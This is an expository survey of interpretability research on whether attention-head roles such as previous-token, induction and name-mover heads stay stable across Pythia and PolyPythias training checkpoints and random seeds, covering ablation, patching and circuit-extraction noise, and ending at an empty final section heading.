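# Stability of attention-head roles across training checkpoints and random seeds

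## Attention heads, their roles, and models with saved training checkpoints

Attention heads are units inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads have a role, meaning a job that a person can describe in a sentence. For example, one head attends to the token just before the current one, and another copies a name that occurred earlier. A circuit is a small set of heads and other components that accounts for one behaviour of the model.

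Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most research on circuits examines one model at the end of its training. That leaves open whether the same head did the same job halfway through, and whether a model trained from different random starting weights would have such a head at all. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats this as a sampling problem, in which researchers analyze a few models and want to draw conclusions about models nobody has analyzed. Much of the evidence comes from two collections of models, Pythia and PolyPythias. Both include checkpoints saved throughout training, and PolyPythias also includes many training runs of the same model.

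### Inside a transformer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer architecture in a way that makes single heads easy to study. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in a model of 160 million parameters). That vector starts the token's residual stream, which is a running total. Each layer has an attention part, which contains several heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time. Both parts read the stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

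The MLP handles each token separately, so an earlier token can influence a later prediction only through attention heads. Each head's output is a separate term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so a researcher can delete or replace that term and see how the prediction changes.

For each token $i$, a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and of all earlier ones. A softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then gives the attention weights (implementations also rescale the scores by a constant):

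$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\,(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

The head averages the values with these weights, $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the stream of token $i$. The matrix $A$ is the head's attention pattern. For the sentence "The cat sat down", with one token per word and invented weights, it might look like this:

| Current token | The | cat | sat | down |
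|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | | | |
| cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | | |
| sat | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 | |
| down | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The row for "sat" has nearly all its weight on "cat", so this head moves some information about "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". The pattern doesn't show what information it moves, because queries and keys determine where the head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes, and the two can vary independently. Two heads with the same pattern may therefore affect the prediction differently.

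### The head types

The invented pattern belongs to a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Trott calls these 1-back heads and expects them in very many models, since the preceding token obviously helps predict the next.

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, an induction head at the second "Mary" attends to "Smith" and raises the probability of "Smith" as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information to the residual stream at "Smith" that the preceding token was "Mary". The induction head's query at the second "Mary" matches this information. The mechanism needs two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

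A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token and outputs the position of that occurrence. Given an item in an ordered series, such as "Thursday" or "11", successor heads raise the probability of the next item, "Friday" or "12". Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is already predicting strongly and make those words less likely.

Name-mover heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the subject of the sentence (the S in the label). Researchers defined both roles on one narrow task, and Tigges and colleagues note that nobody has yet characterised what name movers do across ordinary text.

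### How heads combine: the indirect object task

That narrow task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average difference across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of cases.

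The circuit they describe works by finding the name that occurs twice and ruling it out:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream.
2. A previous-token head has meanwhile copied information about the first "John" one place along, to "and". Induction heads at the second "John" match that record, attend to "and", and add a similar signal about where the first "John" stands.
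3. At the final token, "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and bring the signal forward. They write it where the name movers' queries will pick it up, and this lowers the name movers' attention to both occurrences of "John".
4. The name movers, also at "to", now attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The order of the layers makes this possible, since each stage uses the output of an earlier layer. With heads written as (layer, head) and counted from zero, the four S-inhibition heads are (7,3), (7,9), (8,6) and (8,10), and the three name movers are (9,6), (9,9) and (10,0). The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues also found negative name movers, which lower the probability of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over only when the regular name movers fail.

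In this circuit, the induction heads' output after the second "John" serves as a pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how. Induction heads would normally predict "and", the word that followed the first "John". So a head can pass the standard test for a role and still contribute something else on a given task.

### Ablation and patching

An attention pattern shows where a head looks. To learn whether the model needs the head, researchers have to interfere with it.

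Ablation replaces a head's output with an uninformative value to measure how much worse the model performs without it. The simplest value is zero, but later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, replacing the head's output with its average, for each template, over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This average preserves the grammar and the positions of the names but removes the information the task depends on, which is which name appeared twice.

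A small loss after ablation does not prove that a head was unused, though. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They suspect that GPT-2 had become robust to missing parts through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Activation patching replaces a model component's output with the output it produces on a different input. Tigges and colleagues use the twin sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". A researcher runs the model on the twin, stores one head's output, then runs the original sentence with the stored output in place of the head's own. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, that head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. Wang and colleagues introduced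 path patching, which changes only what the head sends to chosen later components. They used it to identify the S-inhibition heads. When they patched the route from those four heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers' attention shifted back toward the first occurrence of the subject.

The same method can test a whole circuit. If a researcher corrupts everything outside the circuit and the model still gives the right answer, the circuit is faithful. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside their circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained. A smaller set of heads, without the negative and backup name movers, was about as faithful. However, a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 on a scale where the intact model scores 3.56. Several lists of heads can therefore pass as the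 circuit in a single model, so when two trained models yield different lists, part of the difference may come from the search.

### Pythia: one run per size, saved 154 times

At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Researchers can load a checkpoint to apply every test above to a partly trained model. A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomly chosen initial weights, data order, or both.

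*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models for studying training. The team trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and trained a second set on a copy with near-duplicates removed. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, later added models with 14 million and 31 million parameters. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so a model has processed about 300 billion tokens after 143,000 steps.

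Every model has 154 checkpoints: step 0, before training; steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512; then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Induction heads form at roughly steps 512 to 2,000, where the only checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, or about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. A study that relies on the public checkpoints can therefore date such an event only to within one or two billion tokens.

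Within each set, all the original Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order. This makes it easier to compare sizes, since a difference between the 160M and the 410M model cannot come from different training text. But with only one run per size, we can't tell which features of that run are due to chance and which would recur in a second run. Two models may also develop a role at the same step because they have just been trained on the same batches.

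Pythia differs from GPT-2 small in ways that are relevant to circuits. In each Pythia layer, the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel and read the same residual stream input, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP runs after the heads and can use their output. Pythia also uses rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart two tokens are. Finding the IOI roles in Pythia therefore means finding them in a model with a different architecture as well as different weights.

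### PolyPythias: the same model trained again

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supplied the missing repetitions. They trained nine further runs at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M, with the same code, settings and dataset as the originals. That makes 45 new runs with about 7,000 new checkpoints, and ten runs per size when the original is included.

| Model size | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Runs on the standard Pile |
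|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 31M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 10 |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 10 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 10, plus 6 that vary one factor |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 10 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 1 |

In the 45 main runs, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the data. The training code shuffles whole documents and then packs them end to end into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes where the text is cut and which documents sit next to each other, as well as the order of the documents. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore use the term "batch composition" rather than data order. If two of these runs differ in where or when a role appears, comparing them does not show whether the weights or the data caused the difference.

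Six extra runs at 160M can separate the effects of initial weights and data order. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, three "data-seed" runs keep the initial weights fixed and vary only the data order, and three "weight-seed" runs do the reverse. Each of the six differs from the original 160M model only in that respect, according to the notes in EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection. Counting the original, four runs share their starting weights and four share a data order. Van der Wal and colleagues list the six among the released models but do not analyse them separately.

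At each model size, final accuracy on the multiple-choice tests varies little between seeds, except for seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, where the training loss spiked and accuracy dropped. Any average over the 410M seeds therefore depends on whether those two runs are included. On two science question sets, van der Wal and colleagues also compared each seed's answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa settled at around 0.5. Runs with nearly the same score often choose different answers, so they may also rely on different heads.

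### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis, convergent functional pressure, is that the data and the training objective push different runs toward the same roles. Text is full of repetition, so a head that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it will reduce the model's errors. Training should therefore produce such a head from almost any starting point. Trott makes a similar argument for induction heads and previous-token heads, whose functions directly concern the token sequences the model has to predict. The argument is weaker for a role like S-inhibition, which researchers know from fifteen sentence templates.

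The rival hypothesis is that circuits depend on the seed. Many arrangements of heads may predict text about equally well, and the random choices in a training run would then determine which one the model learns. Trott notes that mechanistic differences between biological neural networks are also well documented. On this view, the IOI circuit found in GPT-2 small is specific to that model, and its heads may be a poor guide to those in other models.

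The convergent-pressure and seed-dependence hypotheses differ most clearly in their predictions about timing. Under convergent pressure, a role should emerge after about the same number of tokens whatever the seed. If circuits depend on the seed, the timing should vary between runs, and in some runs the role should never emerge. The original Pythia models are a weak test because they shared their data order, so a role could emerge at the same point in each model because of a particular batch. PolyPythias rules out that explanation by varying the data order between seeds.

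The predictions about persistence are less precise. Convergent pressure implies that a role, once learned, stays somewhere in the model for as long as it helps prediction. The role need not stay in the same head, so convergent pressure is compatible with migration, the passing of a role from one head to another within a run. Seed-dependence is compatible with both persistence and change, because early accidents might fix a circuit permanently, or later training might replace it with another that works equally well. The most informative observation would be a change in the method itself, such as a model that still answers "Mary" but no longer does so by suppressing attention to "John". Migration of the name-mover role to another head would not count as such a change.

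The most direct test is whether a role recurs in independently trained models. If roles result from convergent pressure, every seed should have the role and, on a strong reading, combine the same roles in the same way. If roles depend on the seed, some seeds should lack the role or use it for something else. Neither hypothesis predicts that the role will sit at the same (layer, head) address. A head's number within its layer carries no meaning, so finding a previous-token head at (3,1) in one run and at (3,6) in another doesn't support either hypothesis.

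Both could also be right about different things. Simple roles might recur everywhere while the circuits built from them vary between runs. The odd use of induction heads in GPT-2 small shows how much a head's role can differ from its use in a circuit. Even perfect agreement among the PolyPythias runs would not establish that data and objective are the cause, because those runs also share an architecture and training settings. Elhage and colleagues remark that a head can easily learn to attend to a fixed relative position when the model uses rotary embeddings. Every Pythia model uses them, so if all the seeds develop a previous-token head, the architecture may be part of the reason.

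## When two heads count as having the same role

Whether head roles are stable depends on the criterion for treating two heads as the same. Studies match heads by position (layer and head index), by function, or by several other criteria, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

### Why a head's number carries no information

With its heads numbered $h = 1$ to $H$, a layer adds the sum of their outputs, $r_i W_O$ for each head, to the residual stream of token $i$:

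$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

If two heads in a layer, say heads 1 and 6, swap places and each keeps its own query, key, value and output matrices, the model's predictions stay exactly the same, because the layer adds the heads' outputs together and the order of addition doesn't matter. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) derives it for any reordering of a layer's heads.

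The symmetry carries over to training. The initial weights of all heads in a layer come from the same random distribution, and the updates to a head depend on its weights and the data, never on its number. If heads 1 and 6 had started with each other's weights, training on the same batches would have produced the same model with the two heads exchanged. So when exactly one head in a given layer ends up with a role, each of the $H$ heads is equally likely to be the one. Two runs with independently drawn weights then put the role at the same index with probability

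$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{H} \cdot \frac{1}{H} = \frac{1}{H}$$

If one head in a layer holds the role in each of two runs with different seeds, the chance that it has the same index in both is 8.3% in Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, and 25% in Pythia-14M, which has four. Training both runs on the same data in the same order does not raise this chance. Overlap by chance is more likely when more heads hold the role. With two such heads in each 12-head layer, the runs will share at least one index 32% of the time.

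The calculation fails for runs that start from the same weights, such as the PolyPythias runs that vary only the data order. In those runs, a role could recur at the same index because that head began with favourable weights each time. The calculation also needs adjusting for grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their matrices. Heads can then be swapped only within a sharing group, according to *LEMON* (2026). Unlike a head's index within its layer, its layer number matters, because a head in layer 3 receives only the output of earlier layers, and moving it to another layer changes the model.

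Heads can swap places, but if all the heads in a layer compute their attention differently, the others cannot exactly reproduce any one head's contribution on every possible input. This follows from a proof in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) that the outputs of such heads can cancel on every possible input only if each head outputs nothing. On ordinary text, though, two heads may be close substitutes, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are.

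### Five kinds of correspondence

If the index cannot settle whether two heads are the same, researchers need another standard. Trott looks to neuroscience, where no two brains match cell for cell and researchers compare cell types by gene expression, connections or activity over time. He proposes five "axes of correspondence", or ways in which parts of different models may match. The claims in the last column illustrate the axes and are not findings.

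| Axis | What has to match | A claim of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the head does | Every seed has a head that performs induction |
| Positional | The layer, by number or as a fraction of the model's depth | Previous-token heads sit about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | When the role emerges in training | Induction heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How the head interacts with other components | Induction heads sit in the layer right after a previous-token head |
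| Configurational | The region of weight space the head occupies | The weights of previous-token heads fall in one region in every seed |

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott considers induction heads promising because earlier studies found them to match on four of the axes. Trott knows of no study of them on the remaining axis, the configurational one. Such a study could not simply compare weights, because two heads with quite different weights can operate identically. Multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix leaves the attention pattern unchanged if the key matrix is adjusted to compensate, and the value and output matrices can be changed together in a similar way. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that two products, query times key and value times output, determine what a head does.

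Trott calls function the minimal standard for saying that two models have the same circuit. Components can meet a functional definition wherever they sit, so they don't have to match in position or timing. He compares this to evolution, in which different systems often reach the same end in different ways. He also raises an objection himself, asking why the other four axes matter if function is enough to establish that two circuits are the same.

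He replies that the other axes are useful but not necessary. Learning that two circuits do the same thing but emerge at different points is informative, especially if the gap coincides with another difference between the models, such as size. Agreement on several axes should also make us more confident that the circuits are the same. This reply concedes the objection about identity, since a functional match still determines whether two circuits are the same, and the other axes only describe or support that match.

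I find the second half of the reply weaker for induction heads. Researchers define these heads partly by how they work with a previous-token head, so finding that relation again in a new model adds no independent evidence. For less tightly defined roles, comparing how heads work together is the harder and more interesting test, since the same roles could combine differently in each run.

### Where a head attends and what breaks without it

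Under a functional standard, researchers can test whether two heads have the same role behaviourally, using attention patterns, or causally, using ablation or patching. They turn the results of causal tests into scores for how necessary or sufficient a head is. Trott explains functional sameness with a causal example, in which knocking out each circuit changes each model's behaviour in a similar way. His own measurements of previous-token heads in Pythia use attention alone, and he calls them "purely behavioral". Measuring attention takes much less compute across many heads, seeds and checkpoints.

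The two kinds of test can give different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies a copying task in five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. At the point of prediction, between a third and two thirds of the heads, depending on the model, attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text. That marker holds no information about the target, so an attention test would class these "sink heads" as idle.

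Ablation leads to a different conclusion. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed all the sink heads' connections from the copying circuit, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.4% in Pythia-160M and from 96.0% to 76.7% in Pythia-410M. Removing the same number of randomly chosen connections reduced accuracy further, to 0.9% and 3.4% respectively. The sink heads therefore matter less than a typical part of the circuit, but they still contribute, possibly by suppressing competing signals.

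The name movers in GPT-2 small pass the attention test, yet ablating them barely lowers the model's accuracy. Even when ablating a head does lower accuracy, the drop doesn't show what the head was doing. A head that passes both the attention and ablation tests also may not work the same way on every input. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues (2026) that the same name-mover head can carry different internal signals for different sentence templates while still moving names.

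### One model, many circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues' main experiment concerns a problem already seen in GPT-2 small, where several lists of heads could pass as the circuit. They sorted words by frequency in the Pile and drew each prompt's words from one of four frequency bands. A fifth condition mixed the bands, with common words more frequent, as in real text. They drew three fresh samples of prompts per condition and extracted a circuit for each sample in each of five models, giving 75 circuits.

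They used ACDC, an algorithm that starts with every connection between the model's components and tries removing them one by one. It removes a connection by substituting the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated ones. If the model's output barely changes, the connection stays out. The remaining connections form the circuit, which ranges from about 31% of all connections in Pythia-70M to 3% in Pythia-1.4B.

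Word frequency made a small, statistically reliable difference to which connections ACDC kept, but most of the variation had nothing to do with frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections, while two circuits from the same band, extracted with different samples of words, shared 38.5%. The corresponding figures for Pythia-70M were 76.3% and 79.5%. The low overlap between bands in Pythia-1.4B is therefore not enough to show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

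The circuits also performed nearly as well on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-160M, a circuit scored 92% on the band it came from and 90% on the others, and the difference was no more than three points in any model. In a further test that did not use ACDC, Bayat Makou and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into the run on another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

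In Pythia-1.4B, however, circuits from the rarer words scored 92.1% on the more common ones, while circuits from the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. This explanation is plausible because on a second task, subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

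The circuits varied across the five conditions but shared a core of connections. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M. Requiring all five was too strict, and in Pythia-1.4B this strict core recovered only 14%. The heads in the strict core were largely the expected ones. Previous-token heads were over-represented, as were heads with the induction attention pattern in every model above 70M. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core included all 25 heads with that pattern. The connections that appeared in only some conditions disproportionately involved sink heads and heads with diffuse attention.

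To check whether the method can detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers, differing only in their seeds, on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed that six of them used separate components for each. In those six, circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated extractions under the same rule, and the components specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore find separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

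ACDC may return different circuits for the same computation because two connections can stand in for each other. The algorithm can drop either one, after which the other becomes indispensable, and a slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps. It is unclear whether the model contains independent parallel routes or whether the search just has several acceptable stopping points. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard their evidence as consistent with parallel routes but not as proof of them.

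Any report of unstable circuits could instead reflect measurement noise. Suppose one circuit is extracted from each of two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, and 38% of the connections match. Two extractions from a single checkpoint would have matched about as well. A comparison between checkpoints or seeds therefore needs repeated extractions from each model as a baseline. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. They also recommend testing whether a circuit found in one condition works in another. This is straightforward between checkpoints, because each head keeps the same layer and index. Between seeds, researchers must first decide which heads correspond, for example by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns.

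Listing heads instead of connections hides some of this noise, but a list of heads can look like a complete circuit because the test includes connections that nobody selected. The strict core of Pythia-1.4B scored 12% when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only its selected connections, and 97% when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved. The Pythia experiments varied the prompts but never the seed or the checkpoint, so they don't show that differences between runs are noise.

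### Thresholds and top heads

Labels for individual heads are also noisy. Bayat Makou and colleagues labelled all 1,088 heads in their five models by where each attends at the point of prediction. A previous-token head had to put more than 20% of its attention on the preceding token, and an induction head more than 15% on an earlier occurrence of the current token. In both cases the score also had to be clearly higher than the head's other scores. Their induction criterion actually describes a duplicate-token head, since an induction head is usually defined as attending to the token after the earlier occurrence.

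Switching to the usual criterion left 86.9% of the labels unchanged, but most heads are not induction heads under either definition. About 140 heads changed label, whereas only 100 heads across all five models show the usual induction pattern. The published percentages imply that the first criterion picked out just 27. Two studies using these definitions could therefore agree on most labels and still disagree about which heads perform induction.

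Labels also changed without any change to the model. A fresh sample of words changed between 13% and 23% of them, and halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7% and 35%. Conclusions about groups of heads were more stable. Previous-token heads remained over-represented in the shared core at every threshold tried in all five models, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

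Following a role through training makes these problems worse, because a label can flip at each checkpoint. Many studies reduce the scores of all heads to a single number. Trott, for instance, takes the highest previous-token score at each checkpoint, whichever head has it. This shows when a role emerges, but not whether the same head keeps it. The table gives invented scores for two heads at an early and a late checkpoint, with a threshold of 0.15.

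| Case | Head A, early | Head A, late | Head B, early | Head B, late | Highest score, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16, 0.16 |
| Migration | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 |

Only the full scores show whether the role has really moved from head A to head B or the two heads differ by just 0.02, which another sample of text might reverse. The highest score stays flat in both cases, which suggests stability. With a threshold, head A loses the role and head B gains it in both cases, which suggests migration. Picking the top head again at each checkpoint gives the same answer as the threshold.

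Taking the highest score also favours larger models. If every head had an independent 1% chance of scoring highly by accident, Pythia-14M, with 24 heads, would have a 21% chance of containing at least one such head, and Pythia-410M, with 384 heads, would have a 98% chance. Comparing top scores across model sizes therefore requires a baseline that accounts for the number of heads, just as comparing indices across seeds requires the $1/H$ baseline.

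## When head roles appear in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form within a short stretch of training. During the same stretch, the training loss curve shows a bump and the model abruptly gets better at in-context learning, which means using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, notes that this "phase transition" has become a standard reference point for claims about emergence. Tigges and colleagues cite it as occurring at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens for models of all sizes. With Pythia's checkpoints, researchers could look for the transition at the same point in public models and ask when other roles emerge.

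### Induction heads, name movers and a limit on speed

Tigges and colleagues measured when induction, successor, copy-suppression and name-mover heads appear in training. They scored only the heads that belonged to a circuit. At every checkpoint of the Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B, they extracted one circuit for IOI and one for a "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. To find a circuit, they estimated how much the loss would change if each connection carried a corrupted signal instead of its normal one. They then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

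Each role has its own test, which gives head $h$ a score $s_h(t)$ at checkpoint $t$. Tigges and colleagues added up the scores of all heads in that checkpoint's circuit $C_t$:

$$S(t) = \sum_{h \in C_t} s_h(t)$$

They then normalised the sums across checkpoints to show how the role's total strength develops. The sum doesn't show how many heads contribute, since two heads scoring 0.5 each give the same total, 1.0, as five heads scoring 0.2 each.

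In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learned the greater-than task immediately afterward. Successor heads, which also support that task, emerged at about the same time. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned to do IOI. Copy-suppression heads emerged on the same timescale, but how quickly and strongly they did so varied more between models. Some of the scores measuring these head behaviors later fell, although the models kept performing the tasks.

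Tigges and colleagues conclude that the heads are probably responsible for the new abilities, since the heads emerge at the same time as the abilities or just before. However, this timing is partly a result of the method, which counts a head only if it belongs to the circuit. They warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model still does badly on the task, are generally not meaningful. The dates therefore show when a head became useful for the task, which may be some time after its attention pattern formed.

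Larger models learned faster only up to a point. All models above 70M learned a pronoun task at roughly the same rate, and all models above 160M did so on the greater-than task. On IOI, models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the necessary heads can form only so quickly, even in a large model, which limits how quickly the model learns the task. They could not check this in the two largest models because extracting their circuits would have required too much computation, so those models' slower learning on IOI has not been explained in terms of heads.

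All these timings come from the original Pythia models, which shared their data order, so the agreement between sizes may partly reflect shared batches. Olsson and colleagues published a similar timing for other models before Pythia existed, which is some evidence that shared batches are not the only cause. Measuring how much the timing varies by chance requires several runs of the same model.

### Previous-token heads in 36 runs

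Trott measured previous-token heads in nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes: 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. The seeds differ in data order, so a shared batch cannot explain their agreement. He gave each model sentences from the Natural Stories Corpus, ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head $h$ and every sentence of $n$ tokens, he calculated the average attention to the preceding token:

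$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

The sum starts at the second token because the first has no token before it. For the invented attention pattern of "The cat sat down", the three relevant weights are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, so $R_h$ is 0.94. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it would still score 0.36 on this four-token sentence and 0.14 on a sentence of 20 tokens.

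Trott applied this measure at 16 checkpoints and kept the highest score of any head at each. Twelve are the public checkpoints from step 0 to step 1,000, and the last three are steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. The printed list repeats step 1,000 where the remaining checkpoint should be.

In all four sizes, the highest score began to rise clearly at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Trott fitted a single smooth curve to the scores of all 36 runs, with the logarithm of the training step as the only predictor. Even without model size or seed, the curve accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores ($R^2 = 0.95$), and it places the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. The choice of text made little difference, since in the 14M model every seed showed a rise at around step 1,000 on each of the ten stories.

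Trott also correlated the trajectories of every pair of runs. The correlation averaged 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Among runs of different sizes, it was higher when the models were larger. He sees a possible link to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that larger models trained on more data will represent the world in more similar ways.

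A second analysis only partly supports that trend. Trott placed the runs on a two-dimensional map, with similar trajectories close together. He then divided each size's average distance from the other sizes by the spread among its own seeds. The ratio was 11.4 for the 14M model, 3.37 for 70M and 2.42 for 160M, so the smallest models stand well apart from the rest. But the ratio rose to 4.0 at 410M.

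Correlations this high are easier to reach than they look, because 11 of the 16 checkpoints come before step 1,000, when the scores are mostly low, and the other five come at or after it, when they are high. If scores jumped instantly from 0 to 1, two runs that jumped one checkpoint apart, one between steps 256 and 512 and the other between steps 512 and 1,000, would still have a correlation of 0.87. Two runs that jumped at steps 520 and 990 would have a correlation of exactly 1, because no checkpoint separates them. Real scores rise more gradually, and an average correlation of 0.99 does imply that most seeds agree to within about one checkpoint, which at this stage of training is a factor of two in the number of tokens.

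### Earlier and steeper in larger models

Within the common pattern, Trott found small differences between model sizes. He defined the onset of a run as the first checkpoint at which the highest score rose by more than a set threshold relative to the increase in the logarithm of the training step. He repeated this with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3 and averaged the results. Larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper slope and a higher peak, and all three effects were statistically significant.

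The coefficient for onset is −0.18 for each unit of the logarithm of model size. Trott doesn't state the units, but if both onset and size are logarithms to base ten, onset comes about 1.8 times earlier in the 410M model than in the 14M model. This difference, which spans the whole range of sizes, is slightly less than the gap between neighbouring checkpoints. The coefficient for the peak is 0.07, which implies that the 410M model's highest score is about 0.10 above the 14M model's.

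The three measures also overlap. A model whose score climbs steeply to a high peak crosses a fixed threshold sooner than a smaller model whose score starts climbing at the same time. Larger models also have more heads to take the maximum over. So the result could mean that larger models learn to attend to the preceding token sooner, or that they have more heads and the best of them become more sharply focused.

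Tigges and colleagues found that larger models learned IOI faster only up to 410M parameters. Trott's size effect is consistent with this limit, since his largest model has 410M parameters.

### Agreement on when, less on where

The runs agreed much less on where the previous-token heads sit. A head's index within its layer is arbitrary, so the comparison is by layer. In the six-layer 14M model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Trott suggests that training may have several "attractors" for this role, meaning arrangements of weights that different runs settle into. Across model sizes, he found some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and attention to the preceding token was weaker on average in later layers. He concludes that the timing of previous-token heads is systematic but their location is not.

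That contrast depends partly on the units. Two runs that form the head at steps 520 and 990 count as agreeing in time, while two runs that form it in layers 3 and 4 count as disagreeing in position. The position result also depends more on how heads are scored. When Trott replaced the score with the ratio of a head's attention on the preceding token to its attention on the current token, the timing results stayed the same, but the position results changed.

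His trajectories follow the highest score, whichever head has it, so they cannot show that one head keeps the role. He plots heads separately only for layers 3 and 4 of the 14M model, where the strong heads of each seed emerged at roughly the same checkpoints. He measured only attention, so his results show when an attention pattern appears, while Tigges and colleagues date the emergence of heads that a model uses for a task.

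### The gap between steps 512 and 1,000

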